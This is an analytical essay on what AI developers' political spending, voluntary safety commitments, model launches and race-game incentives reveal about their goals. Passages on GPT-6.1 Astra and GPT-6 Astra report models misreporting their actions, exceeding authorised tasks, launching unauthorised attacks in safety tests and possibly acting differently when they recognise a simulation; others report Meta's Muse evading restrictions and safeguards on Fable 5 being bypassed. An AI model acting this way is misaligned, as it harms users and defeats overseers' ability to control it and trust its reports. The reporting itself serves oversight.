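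The spending and results come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit, 2026), which noted that two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a lower total of $79 million from an independent tracker that covers only House and Senate seats. The networks' own totals may include state races and other costs.

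The donors' aims are clearer from the races they chose than from these totals. Using federal election records, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Of this, $21.3 million, or 42%, went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Bores was running for Congress. The networks' own figures for that race add up to slightly more. Leading the Future had singled out Bores, who co-wrote a law its donors opposed, and this is better evidence of what they wanted than a general donation would be. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the money didn't put an opponent of regulation in the seat. The spending could still have been worthwhile to the donors if it deterred other state legislators from writing similar bills.

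In the general election, Leading the Future backed mostly candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI, so its 85% success rate doesn't show that its money won races. Among candidates in close general election races, it spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, who lost. The winners it backed also didn't always support its funders' positions. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

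### Whose goals the money reveals

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, their executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms. The total doesn't show who decided on each gift. Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which many people read as OpenAI's position. But he dropped plans for a second $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The gift shows what Brockman wanted, though he reversed course in a way that suggests employees could constrain him.

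Investors also give for reasons other than AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's total political giving at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Each man had given $25 million to Leading the Future, so more than half of their money went elsewhere. Their firm also has large interests in cryptocurrency.

Money from a company's own account is better evidence about the company. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that none of it paid for elections. The condition limits what Anthropic can be said to have bought, but the gift could still free the group's other funds for campaigns. Meta put $65 million into its own political efforts and took back $25 million before the vote. Spending against regulation had become less useful as voters turned against the industry, so the withdrawal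 doesn't show that Meta had come to support regulation.

A company that supports a rule may also hope it will hurt competitors. Suppose following a safety law costs any developer $20 million a year. That is about 3% of revenue for a developer earning $600 million, but less than 0.1% for Anthropic at its early 2026 rate. The strictest parts of SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act covers only those that train models using more than 10^26 calculations, so neither would directly burden a small start-up. Other large developers with weaker safety practices are more likely to lose out, because they would have to pay for work that Anthropic already does. This could serve both Anthropic's mission and its market share, and we can't tell from its support for the law which mattered more.

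The industry makes the opposite argument about small firms. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent state rules fall hardest on smaller businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, who opposed the FRONTIER Act's three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers's point is strongest for laws that cover many kinds of business, and much weaker for laws that apply only to a handful of frontier developers.

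A company can oppose a bill through a trade group without signing its own name. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in 2020 that AI needed regulation, and Google belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). In May 2026 the association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports, but he signed it. The association has also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through taxes on the growth it assumes would follow. Google may have asked for the veto letter, disliked it or ignored it, since a trade group takes positions for many members. Its membership shows only that it kept paying an association that asked for the veto.

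## What release decisions show

A company's launches are evidence of how it treats rules it has set for itself. Frontier developers have promised to test models before release, publish the results and put safeguards in place. These promises are easy to keep if the work is done by the time the product is ready. If it isn't, the company has to delay the launch or break the promise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would earn $10 million a day and the promised tests need another three weeks. Waiting would cost $210 million in sales. But the company might also avoid lawsuits that it expects to cost $60 million, and earn $100 million by using the idle chips to serve an older model. The net price of keeping the promise is then

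210 − 60 − 100 = $50 million.

A company that launches anyway values the tests at less than $50 million, either because it cares little about the risk or because it is confident the tests would find nothing. A company that waits values them at more than $50 million, but someone who counted only the lost sales would think it had given up $200 million. If the savings came to more than $210 million, even a company that cared nothing about safety would wait.

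### Sixteen companies and the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on their models' limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence that it was doing what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and anything published after 31 December 2024 didn't count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

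The mean score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies did worst on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues report a mean of 17% for this in their abstract and 22.9% in their detailed results, because Palantir, a data-analysis company, has no points in one count and full marks in the other. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

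A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and a developer with good security has reason to keep the details from potential thieves. Some of the companies also barely develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

High scores can mislead too. Companies had their best average score, 92%, for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them, but those that don't make such models got the points automatically. Cohere, which mainly sells text models to businesses, earned 13 of 30 points (43%), but would have 9 of 26 (35%) without the four points for marking audio and images. Every company earned a point for reporting what its models can do, which it would want to advertise anyway. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two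 child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms stops it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct contradicted it.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scores are weak evidence of what those companies would do when keeping a promise hurt their business.

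### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, uses a wider range of evidence. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected company documents, benchmark results, news reports and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards in six domains that together contain 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

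| Company | White House study, evidence to 2024 | Index, overall | Index, information sharing | Index, existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | B- | D+ |
| Google (DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D- | D | F |
| xAI | Not scored | F | D | F |
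| DeepSeek | Not scored | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not scored | F | D- | F |

"Existential safety" here means preparing for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control. The top three companies all got their best grade for sharing information, so the index also rewards disclosure. The institute says it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It left out spending on securing model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

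Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their weights, even though their customers can add their own safety controls. The choice of indicators partly supports the critics. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and four of the nine did not. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that opposes such a ban can therefore lose credit even if it tests its models carefully.

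The graders also concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct. Examining individual launches can help establish this mismatch, which an average grade can't do.

### Launches that went ahead

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. It had promised the White House that it would report its safety evaluations for significant new models. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Within days of the launch, anyone with a free account could use the model. Google published a short card about three weeks after the launch. In August, a group of British parliamentarians accused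 Google of breaking a similar promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

The late model card suggests that Google put the launch date ahead of letting outsiders check the test results, since three weeks was enough to write them up. It doesn't show that Google skipped the tests. The "experimental" label matters because a company can avoid a promise about public releases by calling a public release something else.

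Gallagher describes the best-documented disputes since then in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies and made several of the accusations, so she presents the accuser's side. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's safety framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

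In its defence, OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, it makes the safeguards depend on something the company can't measure. OpenAI could keep releasing highly capable models until it had a test, although a more cautious developer would assume the ability was present until a test ruled it out. Drafts and emails from when OpenAI wrote the framework could show which reading its staff had in mind. A breach also wouldn't have cost much under California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks. The maximum fine is $1 million, which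 a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, roughly Gallagher's figure for Anthropic at the time, earns in less than half an hour.

Google faced another complaint the same month after updating Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when performance rises materially. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later that Google had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If she is right, Google could have avoided the problem by waiting a week. But the framework, as Gallagher quotes it, promised to evaluate the model, so Google may have kept that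 promise without publishing anything.

xAI had set itself a number. In August 2025 it published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%, and said that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. There may be a case for exempting coding tools, although Gallagher thinks the danger of losing control is greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves. An exemption that xAI had written into the framework would have been more convincing than one it announced when a model failed. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, which could mean that xAI had made it more honest or only that it had trained the model to do better on the test.

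### Mythos and Fable

The safety explanation for Anthropic's restriction of Mythos in April 2026 was at least plausible, although sceptics attributed the restriction to a shortage of computing power. Anthropic's researchers had found that Mythos could write working attacks on the security holes it discovered, without human guidance, sometimes for $50 a run or less.

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public. news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei* reports that the US government imposed export controls shortly afterwards because researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic suspended access to Fable and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Since then, any developer releasing a model with strong hacking abilities has had to consider that the government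 might block it. Fear of the government might therefore explain later restrictions, but it is a weaker explanation for the restriction in April.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released in November, are "the same underlying model". Fable 5.2 has filters against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos 5.2 doesn't have those filters and is only for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The filters don't reduce the computing power the model needs, so a chip shortage can't explain why only vetted organisations get the unfiltered version. This makes the safety explanation for April somewhat more believable, though Anthropic had no filtered version on sale then and may also have been short of chips.

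The two-tier system costs Anthropic less than holding back the whole model would. Most customers can buy Fable, so Anthropic loses mainly sales to customers it won't vet and to those whose legitimate work the filters block. The loss from filtering may have been considerable, since Anthropic advertised that the new filters intervene about 55% less often than the previous ones. Other motives could also explain the system. Vetting reduces the chance that a criminal will use the model and a victim will sue, and reserving a product for approved experts publicizes it as exceptionally powerful.

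Anthropic also restricted Fable 5 in a way that could hurt its competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* reports that the company weakened the model's answers to requests about training frontier models or designing AI chips. Anthropic disclosed this in its system card but doesn't tell users when it happens. It estimates that the restriction affects about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the company gives up almost no revenue.

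A company might limit customers' use of its models for AI development because it worries that AI could speed up that development too much, or because it doesn't want to help its rivals. If speed were the only worry, Anthropic would also limit its own use of Claude for this work, but by September it was reporting that Claude led 26% of its research and development. Anthropic could reply that it supervises its own researchers more closely than it can supervise customers. That argument is reasonable, but it assumes that Anthropic is the right company to have the advantage.

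### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model "Critical" in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a Critical model as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, so the company had a reason to avoid giving it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, has described how such thresholds pressure companies to understate their models' capabilities. OpenAI's rating is therefore more believable than a finding that the model fell just short would have been.

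OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations first and limited the public version's hacking abilities. In November it gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI had used the model to develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

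Companies often release expensive models gradually because they lack the chips to serve everyone at once. That could explain why some organisations got Astra before others, but not why OpenAI limited particular abilities. Concern about misuse would explain those limits, and so would fear of the export controls that had stopped Fable 5 in June. The label "Critical" also signals to security firms that the product is worth buying. In effect, OpenAI withheld the strongest capabilities from the public while selling them to the customers most likely to pay for them.

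At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and had gone beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was "a trade-off". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the model gave up less easily on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to choose between this persistence and keeping the model within its limits.

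OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to sell within weeks, but its loss was smaller than it looks. The day after the news broke, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price. GPT-6 Astra was also still on sale. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, so it kept much of the value of its spending on training.

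Commercial and legal motives could have led to the same decision. Businesses don't want to give an AI agent access to their systems if it exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI might have withheld the model for product quality alone. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face and an Australian health insurance system, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. Another incident would have strengthened his case. OpenAI had also joined calls for slower AI development, and cancelling a release made its position more credible.

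The released model had a similar fault. Before GPT-6 Astra went on sale, the UK's AI Security Institute tested how it behaved in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it completed an unauthorised attack on the supply chain of other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that it might have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. OpenAI's decisions to release GPT-6 Astra and scrap GPT-6.1 Astra are consistent if the later model was worse, or if the safeguards could contain GPT-6 Astra but not its successor. OpenAI may also have raised its standard during a month of bad news. Scores for both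 models on the same test would help to separate these explanations.

Outsiders usually hear about a cancelled release only when the company or its staff talk about it. A developer gets credit for dropping a model over safety only if the decision is publicized, so the known cases probably overrepresent those in which publicity was useful. Delays to training are even harder to see from outside. Anthropic's decision to put off the first stage of training for its next model until January 2027 became public because Amodei announced it (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

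### Meta's Muse

Muse is an assistant that can send emails, book travel and make payments for its users. Meta put off its release in April 2026 and launched it in the United States on 8 September. A week later Zuckerberg said the delay had been for safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited it as an example of how companies already have good reasons to be careful, because users reject assistants that don't follow their wishes and companies are liable for the harm their models do. By his account, a company interested only in profit might have made the same choice.

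Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that Meta had delayed Muse to make it more secure. Meta gave up several months of subscriptions, priced at $20 and $100 a month, when it needed new revenue to justify its spending on AI. But Muse may not have been good enough to sell in April. NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, which carries the Reuters report, lists model performance among the minimum requirements that Muse had to meet, along with safety, security and privacy. In the week of the launch, employees were still reporting that it disconnected without explanation and stopped watching for tickets after 15 minutes.

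They were also still reporting security flaws. Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) describes a test in which Muse got around its restrictions and exposed an employee's private photos. Koebler's *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (2026) reports that Meta hurried to repair a flaw that could have let a user reach sensitive internal databases. The repair shows that Meta was willing to fix a serious fault before launching, and its haste suggests that the launch date had become hard to move by September.

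Muse had been downloaded more than 10 million times by November, when The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!* published a Reuters investigation of more than two dozen internal posts about its mistakes. One employee had received bank balances that weren't his, and another a reminder about a private message in Signal, an encrypted messaging app she didn't recall letting Muse read. Meta called these isolated incidents and said the model had invented many of the apparent leaks. Reuters, working with Signal and the AI Now Institute, reproduced Muse's access to Signal messages. The delay may still have prevented worse faults. Meta's list of the problems that were blocking the launch in April, with the dates it fixed them, would show how many concerned safety and how many concerned a product that didn't yet work.

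## Telling competitive pressure from preference

A developer that cuts its safety work short can blame its rivals. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a study of why such agreements fail, opens with both men's remarks. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

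If the executives and employees are right, a developer that skimps on safety would be careful if its rivals were. But it might instead prefer to go fast regardless of what its rivals did, and use them as an excuse. A simple game-theoretic model shows which evidence could distinguish these explanations.

### The race game

Two firms each choose to be cautious or fast. The table ranks the outcomes for three types of firm, with 4 as the best. The firm's own choice comes first, so "fast, cautious" means the firm is fast while its rival is cautious.

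| Outcome | Type A, the reciprocator | Type B, the opportunist | Type C, the racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, cautious | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fast, cautious | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Fast, fast | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cautious, fast | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Game theorists call the game between two reciprocators a stag hunt or trust dilemma, the game between two opportunists a prisoner's dilemma, and the game between two racers a deadlock. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because racing is so dangerous that even a state that cared only about its own security would prefer mutual restraint.

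All three types rank being cautious alone last, so a firm of any type will go fast if it expects its rival to. Both firms going fast is therefore an equilibrium for every pairing of types, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing only its own choice, so an observer who sees two firms racing can't tell what type either of them is.

Mutual caution is also an equilibrium for two reciprocators, but each has to trust the other enough. Suppose a reciprocator values mutual caution at 10, going fast against a cautious rival at 9, both going fast at 5, and being cautious alone at 0. If it thinks its rival will be cautious with probability p, the expected value of being cautious is 10p and that of going fast is 9p + 5(1 − p). Being cautious is better only if p is above 5/6. A firm that was 80% sure of its rival's caution would still go fast, even though it most wanted mutual caution.

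If a binding rule covers both firms, either both are cautious or both are fast. Reciprocators and opportunists prefer that both be cautious, while racers prefer that both be fast, so a firm's position on such a rule separates racers from the other two. This test works only if the rule covers the rivals that matter to the firm. A company that fears Chinese competitors may think an American law would make it cautious alone, and could oppose that law while sincerely wanting a worldwide one. This is another reason to be careful about inferring goals from positions on state bills.

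An observer can tell reciprocators from opportunists only by seeing what a firm does once it knows its rival is being cautious. A reciprocator stays cautious because it ranks mutual caution 4 and speeding ahead 3. An opportunist ranks them the other way round, so it speeds up. But if the rival can see this and respond, an opportunist may also stay cautious. If the ranks are treated as payoffs, an opportunist would gain 1 by speeding up in the first round and lose 1 in every later round, since both firms would then go fast. It would speed up only if it cared little about the future or expected the race to end soon.

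A firm's conduct is therefore most informative when it thinks its rival won't find out in time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. In the model, restraint is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its newest capabilities until it deploys them. The longer a cheating firm can hide them, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Outsiders may learn about such cheating only later, from an audit, a lawsuit or a whistleblower.

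### Different beliefs about the danger

A firm's type depends on what it believes as well as what it wants. Suppose a firm would earn 100 by going fast against a cautious rival, 70 if both went fast, 60 if both were cautious and 10 if it was cautious alone. Suppose also that each firm that goes fast adds an independent risk of a catastrophe that would leave both with nothing. The table gives the firm's expected earnings for three estimates of that risk.

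| Estimated risk per fast firm | Fast, cautious | Fast, fast | Cautious, cautious | Cautious, fast | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 67.2 | 60 | 9.8 | Racer |
| 20% | 80 | 44.8 | 60 | 8 | Opportunist |
| 50% | 50 | 17.5 | 60 | 5 | Reciprocator |

The firm wants the same money in every row, and only its estimate of the danger changes. *Racing to Ruin* has a similar result. When the risk is low compared with the profits from better technology, a firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. An executive who opposes a rule that applies to everyone may therefore dislike catastrophe as much as one who supports the rule, but think catastrophe less likely.

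In this example, a firm that put the risk above about 86% would be cautious even if its rival wasn't. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that firms may race however large the catastrophe, because the losses from coming second are so large. The difference depends partly on whether a firm expects a careless rival to cause the catastrophe anyway.

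Knowing exactly what two firms want and believe might not be enough to predict whether they will race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, both are stable, so two identical pairs of firms could behave in opposite ways. *Racing to Ruin* similarly finds that if each firm suspects strongly enough that the other will never stop, they race until disaster, even if both would have liked to stop together.

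### Who is left at the frontier

Racing may also be common because the firms that refused to race have dropped out. Suppose ten firms start, and five of them slow down when their tests find a danger. Each year, each of these five has a 50% chance of losing its place at the frontier because slowing down drives away investors or customers, while each of the others has a 10% chance. After three years, an average of 0.6 of the careful firms and 3.6 of the others remain. About 85% of the survivors are then firms that would not slow down, even though no firm changed its policy.

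Because of this selection, competitive pressure can explain an industry's behavior without explaining a particular company's. Competition may have removed the careful firms, leaving firms that would go fast even without rivals. Something similar can happen inside a company when the people who object leave, as several of OpenAI's safety researchers did. The company's later choices reflect the preferences of those who stayed.

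The argument assumes that investors, whose money frontier developers need to pay for compute, would abandon careful firms. Some recent evidence suggests otherwise. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, the largest such share sale in history. Investors bought the shares even though Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but they may have expected its directors to seldom put the public purpose ahead of profit. If so, the sale shows little about how investors would treat a company that gave up a lot of revenue for safety.

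### What the race models assume

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, published in *AI and Society* 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so safety slows a team down. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the teams' enmity.

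Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by a gap of Δ. To win, the second team must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that the leader can safely choose

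s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity raises the leader's safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely because it narrows the gap between the top two.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can raise the risk of disaster. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% when each knows both teams' capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that openness about capabilities makes restraint easier to sustain. The results differ mainly because Armstrong's teams choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond.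 An industry in which companies release new models every few months seems closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

In Armstrong's model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety. All the danger comes from competition, because the model leaves out firms that would be careless even without rivals. It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team and that each team is equally hostile to every other. The model can show how much danger competition could cause, but not whether competition caused a particular company's shortfall.

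Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for competitive pressure. Three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on their research compute would stretch this to 69 months. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the danger falls much less than under the common limit.

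Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research and asks what would make them do so. At that speed, another month's delay would reduce the accumulated hazard by 0.083. Impatience for profit, together with each lab ignoring the harm it could do to the others, would explain refusing a delay only if the delay reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075. Gan attributes the rest of the gap to competition for the market. A lab that simply preferred to go fast would produce the same gap, so the calculation shows how strong competitive pressure must be if it is the reason.

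Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask what would make companies cooperate. They identify five factors:

1. confidence that others will cooperate
2. a large gain if everyone does
3. a small loss for a company that cooperates alone
4. a small gain from cheating a company that cooperates
5. a large loss if nobody cooperates

Pharmaceutical companies, like AI developers, gain by reaching the market early, but regulation, liability and customers keep them from lowering their safety standards to compete.

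Askell and colleagues assume that the company that comes first gains at least a moderate advantage, and they believe many AI companies would prefer safer development. In the race game, this makes the companies reciprocators or opportunists, since racers don't gain from mutual caution. All three authors worked at OpenAI, and the belief about safety makes it look good. But for most of the analysis they treat companies as caring only about profit, because they think other motives would usually favour safety. This is a worst case only if nobody at the company wants speed for its own sake, for example to be the first to build a superintelligence.

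*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on competitive pressure. Participants were paired and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1, but added to that player's own risk of a setback. The planned tests didn't find that players were more careful when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, or that their general willingness to take risks predicted their choices. An unplanned analysis found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had, and tended to choose it less when they were ahead.

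These results fit the pressure explanation, but the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Players who made an unsafe choice in the first round, before they had seen their opponent do anything, were also more likely to make unsafe choices later, so some of them seem to have preferred racing from the start. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt careful firms too.

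### Four tests

One test is how a firm uses a lead. Armstrong's formula gives a rough limit on how much of a cut in safety competition can explain. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a leader could choose a safety level of 0.4 without being overtaken. If it chose 0.1, competition would account for the drop from full safety, which is 1, to 0.4. The rest would need another explanation, such as a belief that the danger was small. No one can measure a real company's lead or enmity this precisely, but the same reasoning works with calendar time. For example, if a firm is three months ahead, competition can't explain why it skipped a two-week test.

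The size of the lead depends on which rival the firm has in mind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' work closely. Competition with China is therefore a poor reason to skip a few weeks of testing. Holding back a release could also slow Chinese developers by giving them less to learn from. But an American company may be only weeks ahead of an American rival, and may not have known at the time that it was ahead.

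A firm also gives evidence of its preferences when it skips safeguards that take little time or money. Competition can explain why a company skips a test that takes three months, but not why it fails to publish the results of a test it has already run, since publishing needn't delay the product. If a firm skips many safeguards of this kind, it probably cares little about them or thinks they don't work. It might also be disorganised, or afraid of giving information to rivals or to people who could sue.

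Reciprocators and opportunists would both gain from mutual caution, so they have reason to offer restraint that others can check. In a serious offer, a firm states what it would stop doing, what its rivals would have to do in return, and how inspectors could confirm both. In September 2026, the leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but the industry's proposals relied on mutual cooperation and some government regulation (Huamani and Chan 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Reciprocators and opportunists would want such conditions, but a racer could make the same offer if it expected the talks to fail.

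If the ranks are again treated as payoffs, a racer loses 1 when its rival accepts the offer and both firms become cautious. If the chance of acceptance is 5%, the racer's expected loss from making the offer is 0.05, which the good publicity could easily outweigh. The offer is more believable when acceptance is more likely, and most believable if the firm stands by it after its rivals have agreed. Failing to make an offer is weaker evidence, because competition law can limit what rivals may agree to.

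The last test is whether the firm helped create the pressure it complains about. A firm adds to the pressure just by entering the race. In Armstrong's model, if the teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, enmity is 1, and capabilities range from 0 to 1, each of n teams chooses a safety level of 1/n. Adding a third team therefore lowers each team's safety level from 1/2 to 1/3.

Anthropic's strategy shows why this is hard to judge. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic pushes other companies to adopt responsible practices by showing that they are possible. He asks recruits who joined because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this works but argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence also pushes others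 to race. Whether Anthropic has made the industry safer overall depends on which effect is larger and on whether another company would have taken its place.

As with Anthropic's compute contracts, a firm's choices before competitive pressure built up are better evidence of what it prefers than its later ones. These earlier choices include any lobbying against a rule that would also have slowed its rivals.

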